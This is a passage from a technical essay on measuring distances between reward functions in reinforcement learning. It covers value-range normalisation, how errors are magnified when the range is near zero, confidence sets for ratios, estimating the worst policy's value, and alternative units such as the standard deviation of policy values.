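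Beyond that point, at least one reward function within the angle θ of the proxy would lose value. The rule prevented every fall in true value in the experiments, but it also stopped many runs in which the true value would have kept rising. As a result, it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment.

Among the cases with a fall, they fitted a line relating the reward lost by stopping early to the size of the fall:

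loss from stopping = 0.388 − 1.863 × normalised drop height

The fitted line reaches zero loss at a drop of about 0.21. On average, stopping early helped only when continuing would have lowered the value by more than a fifth of the value range. This threshold is rough, since the line explains only 23% of the variation, but estimating it at all requires a common unit.

The 19.3% figure is harder to generalise because it depends on the mixture of environments and on how close the proxies were to the true reward, both of which the researchers chose. It shows that such falls are common in small random problems, but a different set of proxies could give a very different percentage.

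### Larger environments and language models

Few experiments have tested these distances on large models, and none from 2025 or 2026 appear to apply EPIC, DARD or a STARC distance to the reward model of a large language model.

Nyanhongo and colleagues ran the largest recent tests, with SRRD. Their data included StarCraft II, hospital records, human play of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and recordings of robots handling objects. In one test, they identified agents by their reward functions. Averaged over 28 combinations of domain and reward type, accuracy was 67% for the Pearson distance between raw rewards, 70% for both EPIC and DARD, and 74% for SRRD.

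All four of these distances remove the scale, so the experiment provides little evidence about normalisation. It does suggest that once the scale is gone, canonicalisation adds only a modest gain on this task. The experiment did not include any STARC distance.

The closest case with a large pretrained model is *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It rewards an agent for reaching a goal described in words, using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The true reward is high if the agent reaches the goal and low otherwise. Both rewards depend only on the next state, so EPIC's canonicalisation reduces to subtracting an average. The EPIC distance then depends only on the correlation between CLIP's scores and labels marking whether each state is a goal.

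The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes EPIC, DARD and STARC as particularly suitable when a dataset contains the true rewards. Datasets for language models rarely do, since people usually judge responses by choosing between alternatives. Canonicalisation would be easy for a reward model that gives one score to each complete response. Adding a constant for each prompt doesn't change the ranking of policies, and subtracting the average score of a fixed model's responses to that prompt removes the constant. The value range is much harder to obtain, because it requires finding the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses among all possible texts.

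Researchers instead evaluate these reward models by testing whether they score the better response higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, built from new human prompts. The paper also examines how well benchmark scores correlate with results when the reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback and in best-of-N sampling, where the reward model picks the best of several responses. Skalse and colleagues made the same kind of check in their random environments, but with a distance instead of a benchmark score.

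## When the value range is close to zero

Dividing by the value range works well when the range is much larger than the errors in the rewards. When it isn't, the division magnifies those errors. After the division, a learned reward that is wrong by only 0.001 can be as far from the true reward as the exact opposite of the true reward is.

### Why a range can be small

The value range can be close to zero because the agent's actions barely affect what happens. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms at every step and gets a reward of 1 for entering the first and 0 for the second, but 99.9% of the time it enters a random room regardless of its choice. Its choice changes the chance of entering the first room by only 0.001, so with γ = 0.9 the value range is 0.01. Gleave and colleagues describe an extreme case where the next state is random whatever the agent does, which makes the range zero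 for any reward that depends only on states. Skalse and colleagues made most transitions in their random environments practically impossible, because otherwise every action would have led to nearly the same distribution over next states.

The value range may also be close to zero because the reward is nearly the same for every outcome. In the three-action example, the reward function (0.001, 0, 0) has a value range of 0.01. This small range could mean the outcomes hardly differ in value, or only that the rewards are measured in millions of pounds.

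Finally, the value range can be close to zero because the large differences in reward are in states or transitions that no policy can reach. A reward function that gives 1 for standing in a locked vault and 0 everywhere else has a value range of zero if no policy can open the vault. Learned reward functions often contain such differences on impossible transitions.

The range is 0.01 for both the unresponsive doors and (0.001, 0, 0), but the two cases can be told apart by their rewards. The doors give rewards of 0 and 1, and the agent receives both constantly. The vault's rewards also differ by 1, but no agent ever collects the larger one. The distinction matters if the environment might change, because repairing the doors or unlocking the vault would greatly increase the range.

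### How the division magnifies errors

Suppose the true reward function is (0.001, 0, 0) and the estimate is (0, 0.001, 0). The values of always taking a, b and c are (0.01, 0, 0) under the true reward and (0, 0.01, 0) under the estimate. Dividing by the value range turns these into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). An agent that optimises the estimate always takes b, so its normalised regret is 1, although it loses only 0.01 in value. The value-range distance between the two functions is 2, the maximum.

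The same error does almost no harm when the range is large. Lowering R1's reward for a by 0.001 and raising its reward for b by 0.001 gives the estimate (0.999, 0.801, 0). The value-range distance between this estimate and R1 is about 0.002, and an agent that optimises the estimate still takes a.

A general bound covers both cases. Let x be the canonicalised true reward, y the canonicalised estimate and n the norm we divide by, and let e = n(x − y) be the size of the error. If neither x nor y is zero, then

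x/n(x) − y/n(y) = (x − y)/n(x) + y · [1/n(x) − 1/n(y)]

The first term on the right has norm e/n(x). The second has norm |n(y) − n(x)|/n(x), which is also at most e/n(x), because the triangle inequality prevents the norms of x and y from differing by more than e. Therefore

n( x/n(x) − y/n(y) ) ≤ 2e/n(x)

Swapping x and y gives the same bound with n(y) in the denominator. This version is useful because a user can usually calculate the norm of the estimate but not that of the true reward.

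Normalised regret is at most the value-range distance, which is at most twice the value range of the error divided by the value range of either reward function. If no single reward is wrong by more than δ, the value range of the error is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.02, so a reward function with a value range of at least 0.4 guarantees a normalised regret of 0.1 or less. With a value range of 0.01, the bound is 4, which is uninformative because normalised regret never exceeds 1.

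The factor of 2 cannot be smaller in general. For four actions with true rewards (1, 1, 0, 0), estimates (1.1, 1, 0.1, 0) and γ = 0.9, the error has a value range of 1 and the estimate has a value range of 11. The bound is therefore 2/11, which equals the value-range distance.

### What happens at exactly zero

Normalisation is discontinuous at every trivial reward. Suppose x is any canonicalised reward with a range of 1. For a tiny positive ε, εx and −εx are both almost zero, but normalisation turns them back into x and −x, which are 2 apart. Wherever we place the normalised zero reward, it will be at least 1 away from one of them, however small ε is.

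No other scale-invariant distance can avoid this discontinuity at zero. If d is scale-invariant, then d(εR, R2) = d(R, R2) for every positive ε. If d were also continuous at zero, letting ε shrink to zero would give d(0, R2) = d(R, R2) for every R. Setting R = R2 shows that d(0, R2) = 0, so d would be zero for every pair of reward functions.

A convention is therefore necessary, and Skalse and colleagues use three in different places.

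A STARC metric keeps the zero reward at the origin, so any two trivial rewards are at distance 0. A trivial reward is at distance 0.5 from every non-trivial one in the minimal L2 version and at distance 1 in the value-range version. Under the minimal L2 version, a learned reward that gives 0 for everything is therefore closer to R1 (0.5) than (1, 0, 0.8) is (0.76), even though (1, 0, 0.8) at least identifies the best action. The zero reward is also closer to R1 than a random reward is, since two unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart. Measuring the angle instead can remove this advantage, because Skalse and colleagues set the angle between a trivial and a non-trivial reward at 90°, the same as for orthogonal rewards.

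Because the distance is symmetric, the convention also gives the same distance in two cases that differ in regret. If the true reward is trivial, no policy can lose anything, whatever the learned reward is. If only the learned reward is trivial, it permits a switch from the best policy to the worst, so the worst-case normalised regret is 1.

The definitions of soundness and completeness multiply by the value range instead of dividing by it. They therefore hold when the true reward is trivial, but in that case they imply nothing about the learned reward.

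In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues replace a zero denominator with 1. The numerator is then also zero, so the regret counts as 0. But this rule may miss some trivial rewards. Each simulated run stops once the discount factor falls below 0.00001, after about 225 steps, and potential shaping then leaves a tiny term that depends on the final state. The simulated values of the best and worst policies can therefore differ slightly when they should be equal. If the code checks only for an exact zero, it divides one of these small errors by another, and the result could be almost any number. About 8% of the random reward functions were probably trivial, based on the estimate in the last section, and half of all the functions had shaping, so this could have affected a few per cent of the comparisons.

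### Is losing all of a small range a large loss?

Skalse and colleagues think it is, because they measure a loss relative to the range between the best and worst policy values. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, take a similar view of training scores. Good scores in Halfcheetah, a simulated running task, are orders of magnitude higher than in Swimmer, a simulated swimming task. Adkins and colleagues point out that Swimmer's narrower range does not make the differences within it less significant, and they rescale the scores in each task before comparing them.

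However, the same loss can be negligible on a scale from outside the reward function. If the rewards in the example above are in pounds, the agent with a normalised regret of 1 has cost its user a penny.

How to judge the loss depends on whether the rewards have a meaningful unit. Reward functions that researchers learn from people's choices usually don't, so the only measure available is normalised regret, which is the loss as a share of the range. If the rewards are in pounds, hours or lives, the absolute loss shows whether the mistake is worth fixing, and the normalised regret still shows how well the learned reward guides the agent's choice among the options it has.

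The size of the rewards cannot replace an outside scale. Suppose a hospital chooses between two treatments with survival rates of 50% and 51%, and the reward is 1 for each patient who survives. The range per patient is 0.01, a hundredth of the difference between survival and death. Yet giving the worse treatment to a million patients would result in 10,000 more deaths. Skalse and colleagues are right that comparing the loss with the norm of the reward would make this mistake look small.

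### Ratios with noisy denominators

In most environments the range is estimated from simulated runs, so a small estimated range may be only noise. Fieller's theorem is a standard statistical treatment of this problem, and *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains it for researchers who divide one measured quantity by another.

Let y be the estimated loss and x the estimated range, with standard errors σ_y and σ_x and covariance σ_xy. If ρ is the true ratio, then y − ρx is zero on average. Dividing it by its standard error gives

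T = (y − ρx) / √(σ_y² − 2ρσ_xy + ρ²σ_x²)

The 95% confidence set contains every ρ for which T lies between about −1.96 and 1.96. If x is significantly different from zero, this set is a bounded interval. Otherwise it is unbounded and contains either all real numbers or all those outside a single interval.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a picture of why. Plot the range horizontally and the loss vertically, and draw an ellipse around the estimate to show its uncertainty. Each possible ratio is the slope of a line from the origin through the ellipse. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, some of these lines are arbitrarily steep, and if it contains the origin, every slope is possible.

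The table applies the formula to four estimates. Both standard errors are 0.1, and the errors are assumed to be independent for simplicity. In practice, the loss and the range both include the value of the best policy, so their covariance matters.

| Estimated range | Estimated loss | Ratio | 95% confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 to 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.2 | −0.54 to 1.24 |
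| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.2 | Every number |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 2.7 | Below −8.4 or above 0.90 |

The first three rows have the same ratio, but only the first of them provides any information. Normalised regret against the best policy must lie between 0 and 1, and the sets in the second and third rows include that whole interval. The last row is more informative than it looks, because it leaves only values from 0.90 to 1.

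Averaging the ratios from repeated simulations does not help. As von Luxburg and Franz note, the ratio of two normally distributed estimates has no expected value, so the average does not converge. If the true loss and the true range are both zero and the errors are independent, the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, and the average of a thousand such ratios varies as widely as a single one. Within one environment, the remedy is to average the losses and the ranges separately, then divide.

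A single environment with a small range can dominate the average normalised regret across environments. Suppose the normalised regret is 0.1 in 99 environments, and in one more the estimated loss is 0.1 and the estimated range is 0.002. That last environment has a ratio of 50, which raises the average from 0.1 to 0.6. Capping each ratio at 1 lowers the average to 0.109, but the last environment's contribution is still mostly due to chance.

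Leaving out environments whose range is not significantly different from zero can make the confidence intervals for the remaining environments unreliable. Franz warns that if researchers report a ratio only when its confidence interval is bounded, the true confidence level of the reported intervals can be arbitrarily low.

### The same problem in training

Some training algorithms also divide by a measure of spread. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If k out of N responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is

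√( (k/N) · (1 − k/N) )

When one response in a group of 8 is correct, the standard deviation of the 0/1 rewards is about 0.33, so dividing by it roughly triples the training signal. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the increase at up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. As a result, very easy and very hard questions get extra weight. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the variant Dr. GRPO removes this bias by leaving out the division.

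With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation cannot be arbitrarily small unless it is zero, which limits the effect. Fractional rewards weaken that limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a recommender whose reward for an item is the share of people who named it. If only one response in a group matches any item, it gets the same boost whether one person out of 40 named that item or all 40 did. One model's training diverged under this scaling, but another model, with an added control on length, trained well.

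### Putting a floor under the denominator

An obvious remedy is to stop the denominator from falling below some minimum. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, do this in DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that they ran on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It divides returns by

max(1, S)

where S is a running average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. Large returns shrink, while returns with a spread below 1 stay as they are. Without the floor, sparse rewards would make S tiny, and the division would amplify the errors of the neural networks that predict the returns.

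We can use the same idea to compare reward functions by dividing each canonicalised reward by the larger of its range and a floor f. The earlier proof still applies, and an error of size e changes the result by at most 2e/f. This also removes the discontinuity at zero.

A floor makes the units matter again. Suppose the floor is 1, the value range is £0.50 and an agent loses all of it. The loss divided by the floor is 0.5. In pence, the range is 50, so the floor has no effect and the result is 1. Reward functions that rank all policies identically can also be far apart. With a floor of 1, the value-range distance between R1 and 0.01R1 is 0.9.

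Tying the floor to the reward function restores scale invariance but causes other problems. A floor of 1% of the reward's norm would depend on the rewards for impossible transitions, which is the weakness of EPIC. A floor of, say, five times the standard error of the range would shrink with more simulated runs, so the distance would depend on how much computing power the user had.

The evidence that a floor helps in training is modest. Adkins and colleagues added percentile scaling, with and without a floor, to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and tried 625 combinations of settings on five simulated robots. Both versions improved results when the settings were tuned separately for each robot, but both increased the dependence on tuning by more than they improved results. The version with a floor did better when only a few settings were tuned for each robot.

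### Reporting the range as well

For a comparison that people will read, it is simpler to report the value range beside the normalised regret, as suggested earlier for the company with two tasks, and to add the range's standard error. Health economists face a similar choice when they divide a treatment's extra cost by its extra benefit. When that extra benefit is close to zero, *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* recommends showing the joint distribution of costs and benefits instead of relying on a confidence interval for the ratio.

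Suppose a report gives a normalised regret of 1, a value range of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.02 for the range. A reader can tell that the regret may be noise, because the standard error is larger than the range, and that if the rewards are in pounds, the best and worst policies differ by only about a penny. Reporting the range and its standard error keeps the normalised regret independent of the units, whereas putting a floor under the range does not.

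This does not help a program that needs a single number, for example to choose automatically among thousands of learned rewards. Such a program still needs a floor on the range or a rule for setting cases aside. The standard error also covers only random noise, not the systematic error that arises when the search fails to find the worst policy.

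## Estimating the value of the worst policy

The worst policy under a reward function R is the best policy under −R, so any method for finding optimal policies can also find the lower end of the value range:

min J = −max(−J)

In a small environment, optimising the negated reward gives the minimum policy value to any precision. In a large environment, this requires training a second agent on the negated reward. That agent may learn a policy whose value is well above the true minimum, which makes the estimated value range too small.

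### Finding the minimum in a small environment

Value iteration is a standard way to solve small problems. To find the minimum, it keeps an estimate W(s) of the lowest value attainable from each state. It starts with zeros and repeatedly replaces W(s) with

min over a of E[ R(s, a, S′) + γW(S′) ]

For example, suppose an agent in a hall can exit for a reward of −1, which ends the task, or enter a cellar for a reward of 0. In the cellar, one action earns 5 and the other −10, and both end the task. With γ = 0.9, the first sweep gives −1 for the hall and −10 for the cellar. On the second sweep, entering the cellar is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so the lowest value for the hall drops to −9 and stays there.

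Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With a discount of 0.95, as in the random environments of Skalse and colleagues, 135 sweeps reduce the error at least a thousandfold. They used value iteration to find both the best and the worst policies. They could have avoided the noise from their simulated runs by solving 32 linear equations, one per state, for the exact values of each policy.

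*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), a paper about attacks on trained agents, points out that choosing, in every state, the action that an agent trained on R values lowest is not the same as following the worst policy. The agent's action values assume that it will act normally afterwards. In the example, a well-trained agent values entering the cellar at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and leaving at −1, so the lowest-valued action is to leave. This gives a minimum of −1 instead of −9, and a range of 5.5 instead of 13.5. Recalculating the action values for the new policy and choosing the lowest again gives −9. In a small environment, repeating this enough times always gives the true minimum.

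### Which way the errors go

Every policy is at least as good as the worst one. Apart from sampling noise, a search that stops early therefore makes the minimum too high and the range too small. Let G be the true range, L the loss from following some policy instead of the best one, and e the amount by which the search misses the minimum. The estimated normalised regret is

L/(G − e) = (L/G) × G/(G − e)

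so the search overstates the regret by the factor G/(G − e).

Missing the best policy has the opposite effect. If the best policy found is worth b less than the true best, the loss L and the range G both shrink by b, and the estimate becomes (L − b)/(G − b). This is at most L/G because the loss cannot exceed the range.

The table shows both kinds of error for a policy worth 8, when the best policy is worth 10 and the worst 0.

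| Estimated best value | Estimated worst value | Estimated range | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |

The regret of 2 is above the maximum of 1 because the policy under test, with a value of 8, is worse than the supposed worst policy, with a value of 9. Any measured policy value can be used as a candidate for the minimum. Doing so here lowers the estimated minimum to 8 and the regret to 1, which is within the valid range but still five times too high. In the last row the two errors cancel, so a plausible regret doesn't show that either search worked.

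When regret is low, an error in the best policy's value affects it more than an equal error in the worst policy's value. In this example, underestimating the best value by 1 lowers the regret from 0.2 to 0.11, while overestimating the worst value by 1 raises it only to 0.22. Someone assessing a fairly good policy with a fixed amount of compute should probably use most of it to find the best policy.

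Overstating regret is the safer mistake when deciding whether a learned reward is good enough, but it can still lead to the wrong choice between two learned rewards. Suppose two teams test their learned rewards against the same true reward, and policy values under that true reward range from 0 to 10. Team A's agent is worth 8 and team B's is worth 7, so the true regrets are 0.2 and 0.3. Each team trains its own minimising agent to estimate the lowest value. If A's gets down to only 5 and B's gets down to 1, the reported regrets are 2/5 = 0.4 for A and 3/9 = 0.33 for B, so B's learned reward appears better than A's even though it is worse.

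The teams can fix this by both using the lower of the two minima, which gives 0.22 and 0.33. Any shared range would preserve the order. But they can't share a range if they work on different tasks, or if each measures regret under its own learned reward. One half of the symmetric measure in the STARC experiments uses regret under the learned reward.

Unequal errors also affect the value-range distance, which divides each reward function by its own range. R1 and 100R1 have true ranges of 10 and 1,000, and the distance between them should be 0. If the search for the worst policy under 100R1 stops at a policy worth 200, the estimated range is 800. The rescaled values of "always a" are then 1 and 1.25, and the estimated distance is 0.25.

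Underestimating the two ranges does not alone stop the distance from limiting normalised regret. The proof works with any positive divisors, and if the divisor for R1 is too small, the true normalised regret is below the proven limit. The limit can fail because of the last step, which is to find the highest and lowest values of the difference between the rescaled rewards. In a large environment, this requires training two more agents, and if they do not reach these values, the distance can be too small to limit the regret.

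### How far a trained minimiser can miss

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on negated rewards and measured their performance under the true rewards. They wanted to learn how much the reward matters in offline reinforcement learning, not to find the minimum. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try things out for itself.

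The table gives some of their results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and for Halfcheetah. CQL and ATAC are two offline training algorithms. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Task and recordings | Algorithm | Trained on true reward | Trained on negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, moderately skilled agent | CQL | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, mixture of agents | CQL | 79.7 | 5.8 |
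| Hopper, random agent | ATAC | 5.6 | 30.5 |
| Halfcheetah, moderately skilled agent | CQL | 57.2 | 42.7 |
| Halfcheetah, random agent | CQL | 30.7 | −5.4 |

In the first row, an agent meant to do as badly as possible scored slightly higher than one trained to do well, so using the two scores as the ends of the range would give a range of −4. The true minimum for Hopper is at most 0.7, the score of another agent in the study, which was trained with CQL on the negated reward using the random recordings. The first agent therefore missed the minimum by at least 88 points.

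Li and colleagues attribute this to the caution built into offline algorithms, which penalise actions that lead away from the recorded data. A Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings tend to be the most successful, and an agent that stays close to the data also keeps the robot upright. Recordings from a mixture of agents contain more varied behaviour, so caution alone doesn't produce a high score for an agent trained on them.

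These figures exaggerate how badly a deliberate search for the worst policy would do. The researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest true score, whereas a search for the minimum would use those that gave the lowest. When they changed the rewards for Hopper, they also removed the data showing it falling, which are the examples most needed to find the minimum. They didn't do this for Halfcheetah, yet the agent in the fourth row still missed the minimum by at least 48 points.

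An agent that can act in the environment while it learns should get closer to the worst policy's value than one trained only on recordings. It may still miss that value if the worst outcome takes skill to reach. For example, a robot can easily fall over, but crossing a building to reach the one machine it can wreck may be as hard as the task it was built for.

### A minimum that is correct but extreme

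Even if the search finds the worst policy exactly, the range can be a misleading unit, because one terrible option can make it much wider, as adding a fourth action did in the three-action example. If ordinary failures are worth about 0 but the agent can also cause a disaster worth −90, the normalised regret of the policy worth 8 falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

One way to interpret the 0.02 is as a gamble. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.98 and causes the disaster with probability 0.02 is worth

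0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−90) = 8

Any policy has the same expected value as some gamble between the best and worst policies, and its normalised regret against the best policy is the probability of the worst policy in that gamble. With a regret of 0.02, the ordinary loss of 2 therefore counts the same as a 2% risk of disaster.

This comparison is right if the disaster could really happen and −90 is a considered estimate of how bad it would be. A chemical plant's operators should worry far more about a controller that might cause an explosion than about one that wastes some material, and the large range reflects that. But designers often add a large penalty only to keep an agent away from something, without checking whether its size is proportionate to the harm. Changing the disaster's value to −190 would halve the regret to 0.01, although the ordinary loss would be the same.

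The extreme minimum also makes ordinary failures look small when none of the agents being tested has a value close to it. Agents with values of 8, 5 and 0 have regrets of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. These regrets rank the agents correctly, but a rule that accepts any regret up to 0.1 would accept all three, including one that achieves nothing useful. This task would also have little effect on an average over several tasks.

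When performance is reported as a single number, an agent that reliably earns 8 can get the same score as one that usually earns 10 but causes a disaster 2% of the time. It is more informative to report the risk of disaster separately and calculate the range over policies that avoid it. In a small environment, this means adding one linear constraint to the linear programme to set the occupancy measure of the disastrous transitions to zero. Scaling, shaping and redistribution still cancel, because they change the values of the remaining policies in the same way as before. If every policy carries some risk, someone has to choose a small amount for the constraint to allow.

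### Why learned rewards are a hard case

A learned reward is most reliable for behaviour like that in its training data. Demonstrations and comparisons seldom include the worst things an agent could do, so an agent that minimises the reward soon reaches behaviour the data doesn't cover. Wulfe and colleagues raised the same concern about EPIC, whose averages include unfamiliar transitions. Minimising makes this problem worse because the agent searches for the transitions with the lowest scores, which are often where the learned reward is most wrong.

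Suppose a learned reward is nearly right almost everywhere, but it wrongly gives −5 a step for standing in a corner that never appeared in the data. Without this error, policy values would range from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the corner and stays there collects −50, so the range grows to 60 and the normalised value of a loss of 2 falls from 0.2 to 0.03. The learned reward does have a range of 60, but 50 of that comes from a single error. A weak search for the worst policy might do less harm here than a thorough one, since it might never find the corner.

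In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models for language models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in each model's vocabulary, which gives the exact minimum over one-token answers. For one small model, they also searched for the best and worst answers of two and three tokens by swapping tokens to raise or lower the score.

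| Length of answer | Lowest score found | Highest score found | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | −9.6 | 4.6 | 14.2 |
| Two tokens | −11.2 | 9.0 | 20.2 |
| Three tokens | −12.6 | 9.4 | 22.0 |

A difference of 2 points between two answers is 14% of the first range but 9% of the last. For a similar question without the one-word limit, longer searches from two starting texts reached −16.25 and −16.97. At least one search therefore missed the minimum, and we can't determine from either result how much lower the minimum is.

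The answers a reward model scores lowest are not the ones people would choose as the worst. Both long searches ended on fragments of computer code. Among single tokens, the small model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while another model from the same developer gave its lowest scores to pieces of code and words for gay people. Christian and colleagues suspect that the low scores for minority groups come from training data in which those groups appear mostly in rejected answers. If we divide by such a model's range, the unit depends partly on its biases against minority groups and on how it happens to score code fragments.

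Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with those of volunteers on a website where people choose between pairs of things, such as sliced bread and bicycle lanes. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The mean τ was 0.29 over all items, 0.19 for the 100 that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. With only 100 items, τ typically varies by about 0.07 by chance, so this is weak evidence that the models agree with people less about the lowest-ranked items than about the highest-ranked. Still, 0.08 is little better than no agreement. The volunteers may also be unrepresentative, and they saw pictures that the models did not.

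One possible reason the model scores the worst answers inaccurately is that people rarely compare two terrible answers, so it learns little about which is worse.

### Checking the estimate

The minimum value can sometimes be deduced without training an agent. If no reward is negative and some policy collects no reward, the minimum is exactly 0.

Otherwise, the usual check is to train several minimising agents from different starting points and keep the lowest value. If each run independently has a 30% chance of finding the worst policy, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five runs finds it. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs may share a fault. For example, five offline agents could all stay upright because they are all cautious.

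Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates also biases the result in the opposite direction. If ten policies are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the lowest estimate averages about −1.5. To avoid this, the user can select a policy with one set of simulated runs and measure its value with another.

If every restart of the search has the same fault, a test with a known answer can expose it. Potential shaping leaves the range unchanged, so searches under a reward function and a shaped copy should give the same range. A user could also add a state with a known, very low reward and see whether the minimiser finds it. Failing either test shows that the search is unreliable, though a search that passes both may still miss the true minimum.

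Proving that no policy is much worse requires a lower limit, which the dual of the linear programme provides. Choose any number W(s) for each state such that, for every state and action,

W(s) ≤ E[ R(s, a, S′) + γW(S′) ]

Applying this inequality at each step of a run shows that W at the starting state is at most the expected sum of rewards, discounted by γ at each step. The average of W over the starting states is therefore at most J(π) for every policy π, and so at most min J. With the best choice of W, this average equals min J.

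The value of any policy is an upper bound on the minimum value, and any valid W gives a lower bound. Suppose the best policy is worth 10, the worst one found is worth 2, and W gives a lower bound of −1. A policy worth 8 then has a normalised regret between 2/11 and 2/8, or 0.18 and 0.25. For many purposes, this range is precise enough that no further search is needed.

If an approximate W violates the inequality by at most v, subtracting v/(1 − γ) from every W(s) makes it valid. With v = 0.1, this lowers the limit by 1 when γ = 0.9 and by 10 when γ = 0.99. In a large environment, W would come from a neural network, and the user could check the inequality only on a sample of states and actions. The result is then an estimate, not a proven limit, because the sample may miss the largest violation.

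Even a rough lower limit shows whether a conclusion depends on the minimum. Suppose teams A and B work on different tasks, with the same losses and estimated minima as before, and each can show only that its true minimum is at least −2. With best values of 10, A's normalised regret is between 0.17 and 0.4 and B's is between 0.25 and 0.33. These intervals overlap, so the teams can't yet tell whose learned reward has the lower normalised regret. If A could show that its minimum is at most 1, its normalised regret would be at most 0.22, which is lower than any possible value for B.

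## Other choices of unit

The worst policy can be hard to find or extreme, so researchers often use other units. One is the value of the best policy minus the value of an average or random policy. Another is the standard deviation of policy values. A third is the difference between the highest and lowest values among only the policies that someone might seriously consider.

### How far a disaster moves each unit

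In the three-action example, always taking a, b or c is worth 10, 8 or 0 respectively. These values average 6, so the best policy is 4 above the average. Their standard deviation is √((4² + 2² + 6²)/3), or about 4.3. Adding a fourth action d, with the earlier reward of −99, adds a policy worth −990 and lowers the average to −243. The table shows each unit with and without d, along with the loss of 2 from always taking b instead of a, measured in that unit.

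| Unit | Without d | With d | Regret of b without d | Regret of b with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value range | 10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Best minus average | 4 | 253 | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Standard deviation | 4.3 | 431 | 0.46 | 0.005 |
| Range over policies that avoid d | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only the restricted range stays the same. The standard deviation grows about 100-fold, as does the value range, and best minus average grows 63-fold. The disaster strongly affects both the standard deviation and best minus average in this example because d is one of only four options.

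In a larger environment, a disaster may require a long series of particular choices. Suppose only one policy in a million is worth −990, and the others are worth 10, 8 or 0 in equal numbers. The value range is still 1,000, but best minus average is 4.001 and the standard deviation is 4.4. These two units therefore barely reflect disasters that are rare among the policies, however easily a trained agent might cause them. If a disaster is easy to cause by accident, a random policy will cause it too. The simulated robot in Hopper soon falls over if it moves at random, so the best value minus a random policy's value is probably close to the value range there.

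The unit can also be the standard deviation of individual rewards, which is roughly how EPIC's L2 norm works. In this example the values are ten times the rewards, so their standard deviations differ only by a factor of ten.

The standard deviation of policy values also depends on how many separate choices a task contains. If an agent makes 100 independent yes-or-no choices, each worth 1 if right, the best policy scores 100 more than the worst and 50 more than the average, but the standard deviation across policies is only 5. A policy that gets every choice wrong therefore has a regret of 20 standard deviations. With 10,000 choices, its regret is 200 standard deviations, so regret in this unit has no fixed maximum.

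### Which units work inside a distance

A STARC distance divides by a norm, and a norm must give R and −R the same size. Best minus average doesn't meet this requirement, so the STARC theorems don't cover it. For R1 it is 10 − 6 = 4, but under −R1 the best policy is worth 0 and the average is −6, which gives 0 − (−6) = 6. Taking the larger of best minus average and average minus worst would restore the symmetry, but would require finding the worst policy, as the range does.

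Multiplying the reward by α multiplies the standard deviation of policy values by |α|, and this standard deviation obeys the triangle inequality. On canonicalised rewards, it is zero only for the zero reward, provided that every deterministic policy has some weight. A STARC distance can therefore divide by it and keep its guarantees, although the constants may be large.

The restricted range fails because it can be zero for a nontrivial reward function. For example, (0, 0, 0, −99) has a range of zero over the policies that avoid d. Taking d instead of a under R1 would also give a regret of 100 in this unit. The restricted range works if the whole comparison leaves out the policies that take d. The guarantees then hold among the remaining policies but don't cover the risk of disaster.

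### Armstrong's two scales

Philosophers and economists have a related problem with utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Like rewards, these numbers have an arbitrary unit and zero point. Someone unsure which moral theory is right may want to add the theories' utilities, weighted by their credence, or degree of belief, in each theory, which requires putting the utilities on a common scale.

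Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) gives an example in which someone has 99% credence in average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average wellbeing, and 1% in total utilitarianism, which aims for the highest sum. In an empty universe, they can create one person with wellbeing 2 or a thousand people with wellbeing 1 each. Weighting the raw numbers by credence and adding them gives 2 for the first option and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99 for the second. Total utilitarianism determines the choice despite its 1% credence because its numbers are larger.

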